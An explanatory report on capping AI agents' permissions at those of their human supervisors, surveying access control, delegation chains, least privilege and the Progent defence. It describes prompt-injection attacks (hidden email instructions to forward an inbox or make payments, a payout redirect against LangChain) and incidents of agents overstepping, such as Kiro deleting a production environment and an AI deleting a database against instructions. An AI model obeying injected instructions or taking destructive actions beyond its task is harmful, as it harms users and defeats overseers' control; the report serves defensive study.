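# Should AI agents be given only the actions their human supervisors can also take?

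## What the rule says and the different things it could mean

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through tools in a loop, without a person directing each step. A tool is software that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's customer database. Firms use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. An agent's supervisor is the person who sets its task, can stop it and is responsible for what it does.

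One proposal for keeping AI agents safe is that an agent should be able to do only what its human supervisor could also do and check. This wording could mean several different rules. One of them has few drawbacks, but others would forbid much of what people want agents for.

### What happens when an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. In its example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to the project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. A program wrapped around the model combines this request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a command that prints the README. The program runs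 the command, adds the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which may then request another command. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message instead, in this case that the diagram is in place. There can be hundreds of tool calls before that message, and the real product is often the changes they make to files.

The text given to the model also describes a sandbox and lists the folders the agent may write to. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that an agent can change without affecting anything outside it. A permission is a right, enforced by a computer system, to carry out a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading a folder or deleting rows from a table.

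An agent's permissions only partly determine what it can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research on how people might lose control of AI systems, distinguish permissions from affordances, the resources and opportunities in an agent's surroundings that let it affect the world. An agent needs both. To post on a social media site, for example, it needs a working connection to the site and permission to publish. It may have a connection that lets it read posts but no permission to publish, or permission to publish but no connection.

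How much an agent can do is also separate from how closely anyone watches it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an agent that has high autonomy but very little reach, because it runs all day in the background without supervision and its only tool is a calculator. The proposed rule mainly limits reach, though the words "and check" also concern autonomy.

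### Four readings

A run is any timed series of actions. Deleting one record at noon is a run, and so is deleting 40,000 records between 12:00 and 12:01. A is the set of all runs the agent could make with its tools and permissions. Each reading of the rule defines a set of runs in terms of the supervisor and requires A to be a subset (⊆) of that set.

1. A ⊆ P, where P contains the runs made up entirely of actions the supervisor has permission to take.
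2. A ⊆ C, where C contains the runs made up entirely of actions the supervisor could carry out in person, one by one, given enough time. Skill and equipment count here and permission does not.
3. A ⊆ H, where H contains the runs that are no faster and no larger than a person could manage by hand.
4. A ⊆ V, where V contains the runs that the supervisor could examine, and stop or undo, before they do harm.

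Taken literally, the third reading, "could do it at the agent's speed and scale", would include the second, since anyone able to delete 40,000 records in a minute can delete one. This report therefore uses H only for speed and scale, and C for skill.

None of the four readings follows from the other three, because for each one an agent can break it and satisfy the rest. Suppose a payroll clerk's agent has an administrator's login that the clerk lacks. The agent changes one salary a day, on a screen the clerk knows well, and each change waits overnight so that the clerk can review and cancel it. This agent breaks only the first reading. A shop owner who cannot program has the right to alter the shop's website. The owner's agent rewrites the layout code of one page a day and puts the result on a private preview, where the owner can try it and reject it. This agent breaks only the second. An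 agent that renames 40,000 photographs in a minute breaks only the third, provided the photographer has permission to rename them, could rename any of them by hand, and can restore the old names at any time. An agent breaks only the fourth if it attaches the wrong file to an email and sends it before anyone sees it, when the supervisor is allowed to send such emails and sends them every day at the same pace.

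The full rule demands all four at once: A ⊆ P ∩ C ∩ H ∩ V.

P and C test each action separately, whereas H and V test the run as a whole. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, points out that permissions which look harmless one at a time can add up to a risk that a permission-by-permission review misses. The point concerns agents whose actions follow on from one another across several systems. A simple case would be permission to read the customer list combined with permission to send outside email. The supervisor may well hold both, so the first condition would not reveal the risk.

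Limits on permissions and limits on speed also differ when agents delegate to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent handing part of its task to another agent pass on only the permissions that part needs. If every agent in a chain does this, the last one still has no permission that the first supervisor lacks, however long the chain is. Limiting each agent to human speed does not limit the group in the same way, because a hundred such agents together can work at a hundred times human speed.

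### Forty thousand deleted records

Suppose an employee of a mail-order firm has permission to delete customer records. The firm's screen shows one record at a time, and opening a record, clicking "delete" and confirming takes about 15 seconds. The employee tells an agent to remove customers who have not ordered for three years. The agent works through a software interface, which lets one program send commands to another without a screen. The agent treats an empty "last order" field as a very old order and deletes 40,000 records in one minute, many of them for people who had just signed up.

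The employee had permission to make every one of those deletions, so A ⊆ P holds. A permission cap, the rule that an agent may hold no permission its supervisor lacks, would not have prevented any of them.

Whether the employee could have done it depends on how we describe the act. An employee who can use the screen and cannot program could have deleted a record but not sent a bulk command through the software interface. The second reading therefore gives opposite answers under the two descriptions, and anyone writing it into a policy would have to choose one first.

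The agent clearly fails if the rule requires it to work at a human pace. An employee would need 167 hours, or about 21 working days, to do the job by hand, and the agent did it ten thousand times faster. Working more slowly would have helped here, because the employee would have got through only 1,920 records in the first full day, and a customer's complaint the next morning could have stopped the work there.

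Under the fourth reading, the answer depends on whether deleted records can be recovered, even when the agent, the permissions and the speed are the same. If deletion is final, the employee would have had to check the records before they were deleted, and nobody could have examined 40,000 of them in the minute available. If the system keeps deleted records for thirty days, and customers lose nothing they need in the meantime, the employee can search the deleted set for anyone who joined this year and restore them.

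So an agent and a person with the same permissions can have very different effects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the general point that organisations' systems for checking identity and granting access were built for human users and do not fully account for the scale and speed of agents. When the firm gave its employee the right to delete records, it presumably relied in part on the slow screen to limit deletions, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

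### Where the idea comes from

No author seems to have stated the whole rule. The closest statements each cover only one reading, and the worry behind two of them is much older than AI agents.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may lose control of machines simply by being slow. A machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to matter. Wiener's example is a factory set to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the information that it needs stopping. A supervisor needs both, just as a patient with healthy muscles will still fall over without a sense of where their limbs are, and V above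 includes both. He concluded that where nobody can step in before the action is complete, people had better be quite sure the machine has the purpose they really want. He did not conclude that machines should run at human speed.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), contained an early proposal to restrict agents built on language models. It suggested constraining an agent's "action-space", the range of actions it can take. Some actions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, would require the user's approval, and others, such as controlling weapons, would be forbidden. Agents might also "time out" at intervals until a person had reviewed and reauthorised them. These limits depended on how dangerous an action was, not on whether the user could take it, since many users can make a large bank transfer. The paper noted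 that an agent could get round such limits by, for example, emailing somebody and persuading them to take the forbidden action. It also warned, as others have since, that the safety gained must be balanced against the agent's loss of capability and usefulness.

The checking reading is stated most clearly in a short talk from December of the same year. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, proposed a "leash" under which an AI system must get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a high-value transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "OK", and the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman's proposal requires the supervisor to actually check these actions, so it is stricter than A ⊆ V, which requires only that the supervisor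 could check in time.

Of the possible readings, writers on computer access now state the permission reading most directly. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on the law and economics of agents that act inside a person's online accounts, would limit the agent's authority to the account holder's existing rights. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an employee's AI assistant that inherits the employee's rights to open documents, so the firm doesn't have to write its access policy twice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar limit as a rule of thumb.

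The ability reading has only an indirect source. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels, and at the second the user can take over the agent's work at any moment and finish it. From the third level up, there may be no way to do this, and the user can only pause the agent and ask for changes. Taking over is little use to someone who could not do the work, so the lower levels depend on something like A ⊆ C, meaning that the supervisor is able to do whatever the agent can do. C can still be large. Some agents work mainly through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, and IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action a person can take with a computer and browser, which greatly widens its reach.

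### Why someone would want the rule, and why someone would not

The first attraction of the rule is accountability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes human authority as the purpose of an access system for agents, meaning that a person can delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with it, intervene while it runs and contest the result. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. If an agent has no powers beyond its supervisor's, the supervisor had the authority for each of its acts. But the employee in the invented case had that authority and still had no chance to prevent the damage. A supervisor can fairly be held accountable for an agent's actions only if the checking condition also holds.

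Supervisors may need to take over an agent's unfinished work, which is a separate argument for the ability reading. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that someone switches off while it is arranging a meeting of five people, after it has sent two invitations. Any supervisor can send the other three, but one who cannot read code would have more trouble finishing a database rebuild that an agent left half done. Another remedy the paper suggests is for the agent to prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. That weakens the case for A ⊆ C, at least for tasks simple enough to have a fallback.

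Another concern is how much damage an agent could do. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. Organisations have long experience of limiting what one careless or dishonest employee can do, and Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that much of it applies to agents: keys that open one office, logins that reach only some files, and proposals that colleagues review before anyone acts on them. The analogy works well for permissions but less well for speed, because many of those arrangements were developed for workers who could do only so much harm in an afternoon.

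The main objection is that an agent may be valuable because it does what people cannot. The benefits Shavit and colleagues list include completing tasks beyond the user's skills and doing familiar tasks faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. A ⊆ C forbids the first benefit, and A ⊆ H forbids most of the second. Schulman conceded that the leash would slow things down and remove many of the possible benefits of AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, argues that even where effective oversight is possible, its cost can undermine what customers are paying for, an agent that works on its own. The permission reading avoids nearly all of this objection, since an agent can be very fast and very skilled while staying within its supervisor's permissions.

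Some critics would keep human oversight but drop the comparison with the supervisor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. So it recommends human decisions at chosen points, with the number depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Under that scheme, an agent might be allowed to delete 40,000 records in a minute from a database that is backed up, but need a person's approval to delete one record from a database that is not.

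## Capping an agent's permissions at those of the person it works for

Most office computer systems already check, at every request, whether the person making it may open that file or change that record. Under a permission cap, when an agent makes the request, the system also checks what the agent's supervisor, who is usually its user, may do. It refuses anything the supervisor could not have done under their own login.

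### From login to allowed action

Red Hat, which sells software for running companies' servers, built a demonstration with five documents, three employees and four agents. Four of the documents each belong to one department, and the fifth is public. One employee, Bob, may read Finance and Admin documents. An administrator has set up an agent, summarizer-tech, to read Finance and Engineering documents. In a system of this kind, a request goes through four steps:

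1. Bob logs in, and the company's login service confirms his identity.
2. Bob asks the agent for a summary. The login service issues a token, a short signed record that names both Bob and the agent.
3. The agent asks for a document. Software around the agent sends the request and the token to a policy engine, a program that holds the company's access rules.
4. The policy engine looks up Bob's departments and the agent's departments, and allows the request only if the document's department is on both lists.

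Under this rule, an agent working for a user can use exactly those permissions that the user holds and the administrator has also given the agent.

| Document | In U (Bob)? | In G (agent)? | In E (agent working for Bob)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | no | yes | no |
| Quarterly financial report | yes | yes | yes |
| Admin policies | yes | no | no |
| HR guidelines | no | no | no |
| All-hands summary (public) | yes | yes | yes |

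Bob can open three documents himself but only two through the agent. Another agent in the demonstration has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the HR guidelines. Since everything in E is also in U, the agent satisfies the permission reading of the rule, A ⊆ P.

The check has to happen outside the AI model. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, explain that an attacker can take over the model by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. If the model did the checking, a hijacked model would approve its own requests. An outside check adds almost no delay. Theirs took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, while the model takes at least a good fraction of a second to produce each request.

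A token records what was true when it was issued, so it may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. *Overlaying Governance* proposes checking the current facts at each request. In its example, a user lends an agent access to a folder for one hour. The agent can open the folder only while the user may view it, the hour has not run out, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that owns the folder. If any of these stops being true, the next request fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would go further and have the withdrawal of a permission interrupt an agent in the middle of a long task.

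### Borrowing the user's identity

A simpler way to give an agent its user's permissions is to hand it the user's own token, which Red Hat calls impersonation. The agent then has E = U, which satisfies the cap, but anyone who takes over the agent gets all of Bob's permissions. The logs also show Bob opening the files, even though the agent did, and if the agent passes work to other agents, they all appear as Bob too.

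Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework from IMDA, dated May 2026, recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a named user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent permissions beyond their own, such as access to data they may not see, and the organisation should record what they delegate.

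Read literally, this rule of thumb is weaker than the intersection rule because it restricts only what a user can grant. The framework also lets agents hold permissions defined in advance for their role, and the rule of thumb doesn't cover those. For example, a human-resources agent might have access to every salary because its role requires it, without any user having granted too much. The rule of thumb leaves open whether that agent may give those salaries to a clerk who isn't allowed to see any.

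### The confused deputy

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same example. If the agent answers, it uses its own permission to do something for a person who lacks that permission. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, after a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. To collect statistics on how people used the compiler, Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed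 it to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for a given action. He considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and some users might have a legitimate reason to send output there.

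The cap prevents the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. If a deputy acting for a user can exercise only the privileges that user has, the first and last conditions cannot both hold.

Hardy's case also shows a drawback of the cap. The compiler needed to write to the statistics file, but Tymshare could not let customers write there. Under E = U ∩ G, the compiler could not have overwritten the billing records, but it could not have recorded any statistics either. Any service that does something its users may not do directly has this problem. For example, a bank's agent that transfers money for a customer must change a ledger the customer has no right to edit.

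Hardy's own solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to apply the cap to whatever the user asks for and keep a short separate list of permissions for the agent's own duties, such as writing to a log. A strict version of the rule would forbid this exception.

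### When the request comes from somebody else

The cap compares the agent's permissions with those of the user who logged in, but someone else may have caused the agent's action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the task's read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, and the payment goes out.

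Suppose the user is an accounts clerk who makes payments every day. Then the payment is in U, and it is also in G if the agent was set up for finance work. The cap allows the payment because the system checks the clerk's permissions, even though the request came from the email's sender, who has none. A limit set for the task, allowing the agent to read invoices but not make payments, would stop it.

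Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether common software for building agents would catch a payment like this. He audited LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of each call, such as the account number, against a policy the model cannot change. In a demonstration with a mock shop, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a scripted request to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, and the change went through. A separate program that compared the account with a list of approved ones refused the same request.

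Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of how often 27 models fall for such attacks. The injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for high volumes of work, attempted the action in 60% of trials, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. An attacker who can write to an agent's inbox therefore has a fair chance of using its user's permissions, and under the cap the harm depends on how many permissions that user has.

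### Agents with several users

IMDA acknowledges that current login systems generally assume a single individual and have difficulty with an agent that serves people with different permissions. This problem would arise if the three employees in Red Hat's example shared one agent in a group chat. Alice may read Engineering and Finance documents, Bob may read Finance and Admin, and Carol may read only HR.

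The strictest approach gives the agent only the permissions that all its users share. Alice and Bob share access to Finance and the public document, but once Carol joins, only the public document is left. Pooling everyone's permissions instead widens access, since Bob could then read the HR guidelines by asking the agent for them.

A better method is to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it. But this controls only which documents the agent opens, and the agent may remember what it has read. If it summarises the HR guidelines for Carol and keeps its notes, it can later answer Bob's question about the guidelines without opening a file, so the policy engine has no file access to block. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a separate memory for each user or record where every remembered fact came from.

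### Agents that start other agents

Narrowing works well down a chain, at least on paper. In Red Hat's design the token lists everyone involved, and the policy engine intersects all their permissions. If Alice delegates to summarizer-tech, and that agent asks a reviewing agent with access to Engineering and Admin for a second opinion, the reviewer can use only Engineering:

{Engineering, Finance} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} ∩ {Engineering, Admin} = {Engineering}

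*DelegateGuard* (2026) extends the same principle beyond documents. Each handover can tighten the limits on the purpose of the work, the operations allowed, where data may go and how many further handovers can follow, but can never loosen them.

Common tools mostly leave this to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells access controls for agents, ran the attack scenarios on LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of these three frameworks for building groups of agents restricts by default what a sub-agent inherits. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It ties each token to one server and allows short-lived tokens, but does not narrow permissions at each handover.

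They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented company with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 if it had received its parent's whole credential, but an average of 1.5 if its credential had been narrowed. These figures depend on the sizes chosen for the company and the subtasks. They argue more generally that the possible damage depends on the task when credentials are narrowed, but grows with the company's systems when credentials are shared.

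Agents can also get round a cap by asking one another for help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends its request to an agent that has it. The receiving agent treats the request as legitimate and carries it out. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, but the user at the start of the chain has obtained something outside U. To prevent this, agents have to pass on the user's identity with the request, so that the last system in the chain can check it. The paper also describes the risk of sub-agents that keep running after the agent supervising them has stopped.

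### Agents with no single user

Red Hat's policy engine refuses any request not made on behalf of a user, and *Overlaying Governance* requires every chain of delegation to start with an authorised person. Either rule would block an agent that starts automatically when a server fails at night, unless someone delegates their permissions to it in advance.

It is not obvious whose permissions should set the cap. The administrator who installed the agent may have access to nearly everything, so the cap would hardly restrict it. IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a department, but a department's combined permissions can be more dangerous than those of any member. Many firms have one clerk enter payments and another approve them, so that neither can steal alone. An agent with both clerks' permissions could enter and approve the same payment. Naming one ordinary employee as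 supervisor avoids this and gives the cap a clear meaning, but the agent stops working when that employee leaves or changes jobs.

### The Kiro outage

An incident at Amazon shows what can happen when an agent has exactly its operator's permissions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (GeekWire, *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*). The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*). The engineers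 did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions assigned to people doing a particular job) and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had enquired about it. The company had told the Financial Times that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second outage had hit AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that that event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

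The two accounts differ on what caused the outage, but in both, Kiro took only actions that the engineer also had permission to take. Capping Kiro's permissions at the engineer's therefore did not prevent the outage.

If Amazon is right about the cause, the agent inherited a mistake in a person's permissions. People often have access they don't need, and a cap based on their permissions lets the agent have that access too. It may do no harm for years when only the person has it, because they have no reason to use it or know better. An agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task may use it on the first day.

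If the Financial Times is right, the agent got the engineer's permission without the condition that normally came with it. Normally, an engineer could make such a change only if a colleague agreed. A company can build that condition into the software, which then refuses the change until the colleague approves. An agent capped at the engineer's permission is then subject to the same condition. But if the second approval is only a custom, the software's list of permissions shows only that the engineer may delete the environment, and an agent with the same permission can delete it without a colleague's approval.

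Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to the production systems that customers use, makes sense on either account. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says that nobody should have that much access without review by a colleague, with or without AI. The article also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. A review that depends on developers' habits may well lapse when an agent does the work.

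Amazon is surely right that any tool could have caused the outage as far as permissions are concerned, since an engineer with the same role could have typed the same commands. But we can't tell from a single incident whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

One possible response is to require more approvals for an agent's work than for a person's. eWeek reported (*Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, March 2026) that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

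### The case for letting agents do whatever their users may do

The cap sets a maximum on an agent's permissions, while Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* for something closer to a minimum. They write that a user who is entitled to use an online service should be able to do so through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. They would leave it mainly to the user to decide which of the user's permissions the agent gets, whereas many websites now ban automated visitors altogether.

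They mainly argue that a delegate claims no new right. When a relative makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, the relative exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the relative also blocks the patient. Likewise, they argue, website operators should be no more concerned with whether a customer uses an agent than with which browser the customer uses. One objection they consider is that websites are allowed to stop customers from sharing accounts with other people. They reply that another person might otherwise have paid for access, while an agent would never have been a customer.

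Some permissions, though, make sense only for people, or only at the rate people use them. Websites have reported that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. In March 2026 an agent named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, so the agent's owner could presumably have made the same edits by hand, but several hundred such agents would produce more than the volunteers could review. In an online support group, a member may be welcome to post because the other members want to talk to people, and that reason doesn't extend to the member's agent.

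Pattison and colleagues accept all of these as possible grounds for restriction. A website could restrict agents to address a concrete risk, provided no milder measure would work and the restriction's harms did not outweigh its benefits. It could not restrict them just to keep customers locked in or to favour its own agent. These exceptions turn the claim into a default that puts the burden of proof on the website, which makes it much easier to defend.

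The comparison with a browser is weaker, because a hijacked agent may send money when a page contains a request for it, and a browser doesn't. The agent would then be using its user's permissions on the website to serve an attacker. Pattison and colleagues mention prompt injection and answer that they want agents to act only within the scope their users have delegated, with authenticated credentials. But in the invoice case, the agent would have been within that scope if its clerk had delegated payments as well as reading. Their principle works better in the Kiro case, because it holds an agent to its user's limits. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval could not avoid that requirement by delegating the work to an agent.

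*Delegation Rights* examines the same conflict with an economic model of a user, a company that provides agents, and a platform such as a shopping site. If the platform can exclude agents at will, the user and the provider invest too little in adapting an agent to it, because once they have spent the money, the platform can demand a share of the gains or shut the agent out. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the provider has too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.

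The paper therefore proposes certification. Platforms could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met standards for user authorisation, record-keeping, request rates and data protection, but they could exclude any other agent. In the paper's simulations, this loses less value than either extreme, though the authors chose the parameter values and call the results illustrative. Their analysis also favours platform control where risks to third parties dominate, such as on social networks that hold information about users' friends. The paper, though named after delegation rights, therefore does not support giving an agent every permission its user has.

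US courts have begun to consider whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent use a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. In March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to the law firm Jones Day in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on an earlier case in which a platform could withdraw a third party's access even though users had consented to it. A federal appeals court overturned the order on August 4. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the court reasoned that the main US anti-hacking law concerns access by a person and that the agent is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

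This falls well short of a right to delegate. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under that law and its Californian counterpart, and sent the case back to the lower court, as the Technology & Marketing Law Blog reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Platforms can still forbid agents in their terms of service. The court's reasoning also depended partly on how the product works. The court noted that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's own computer to Perplexity and receives instructions back, and that it "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. That would be harder to say of an agent that logs in from its maker's servers and works while its user is asleep.

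## Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

An accounts clerk may have permission to read invoices, pay suppliers, edit suppliers' bank details and export the customer list, because the job requires each of these at some point in the year. If the clerk asks an agent to summarise this morning's invoices, the agent needs only permission to read invoices, but under a permission cap it could have all four permissions because the clerk has them.

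Least privilege is the stricter principle that a person or program should get only the permissions its current task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in 1975 for computer systems in general. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes them as saying that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The cap limits the agent to permissions the user has, and least privilege further limits it to those the task needs. Any other permission can't help with the task, but a mistaken or hijacked agent can still use it.

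### Working out what a task needs

Wu and colleagues study agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to teach an agent a new job. A skill called deep-work records how long the user spends on focused work. When the user asks for a graph of the past seven days, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on the messaging app Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history to send out. The user could do all of this, so a rule limiting the agent to actions the user can take would allow it.

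Under their definition, an action is excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task would still succeed without it. They test the second condition by rerunning the task without the action. Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. For example, sending a report to an outside address is excessive if the user wanted a local summary, but necessary if the user asked for the report to go there.

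The permissions a task needs can also depend on the plan the agent chooses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a report from company records. The agent can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them.

A system called MiniScope assigns each permission a weight and computes the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one such set. For example, an agent might find the time of a meeting by reading the user's calendar or by reading the invitation in the user's inbox. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is more sensitive to determine the least permission the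 agent needs.

### How Progent limits a single task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy for the current task.

1. The user asks the agent to do what an email headed "TODOs for the week" requests. From this request and the list of tools, a language model writes the first policy. It allows a single action, a search for emails with that sender and subject.
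2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding three tools, which read emails, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. This widens the policy, so it takes effect only after someone approves it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now proposes that Slack messages may go only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it at once.
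4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls the tool for sending email. No rule allows this, so Progent blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, and the task is complete.

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are details of the call such as the recipient or the amount. A condition can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number below some limit or text that fits a pattern. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool without using an AI model, starting with the rules that forbid its use. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. If none matches, Progent refuses the call.

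After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or send the agent an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which includes the reason for the refusal and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. With this message, the agent in the example could still finish its task after Progent blocked the email.

An AI model writes the policies, and it may make mistakes or be misled by the same hidden instructions as the agent. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Otherwise the change needs no approval, because it gives the agent no new permissions.

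Approvals are the weak point. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both reached the agent in emails. The solver can determine that each would widen the policy, but not which one the user would want, so the person or program that approves changes has to decide. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates in their tests were of this kind, so a person would at least have few to consider.

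### Fixed limits and limits that change

A company could fix the policy when the task begins, and a person could then read all of it before the agent starts. But the agent often doesn't know at the start what it will need, as with the email it had yet to read. A fixed policy must either include permissions the agent might need or stop the task when one is missing.

Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, with attackers' instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. With no defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. Keeping the first policy fixed reduced this to 2.5%. Automatically accepting every change to the policy reduced it to 1.0% and let the agent complete more tasks than the fixed policy did. When a person reviewed the first policy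 and every proposal to widen it, no attacks succeeded, though that reviewer had strong security awareness.

Automatically accepting every policy change was safer than allowing none, probably because most changes narrow the policy. For instance, once the agent knows the right recipient, the policy can exclude all the others.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Progent separately in *Ajar* and found the same effect. They argue that the attack success rate depends on the agent as well as the defence. If the agent ignores a malicious instruction, the attack fails even if the defence would have allowed it. They therefore gave the defence calls the agent never made and recorded which ones it would allow. They produced 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

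They give each unnecessary call a weight w for the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A defence's leakage is the weighted share of these calls that it allows:

leakage = (sum of w over unnecessary calls allowed) ÷ (sum of w over all unnecessary calls)

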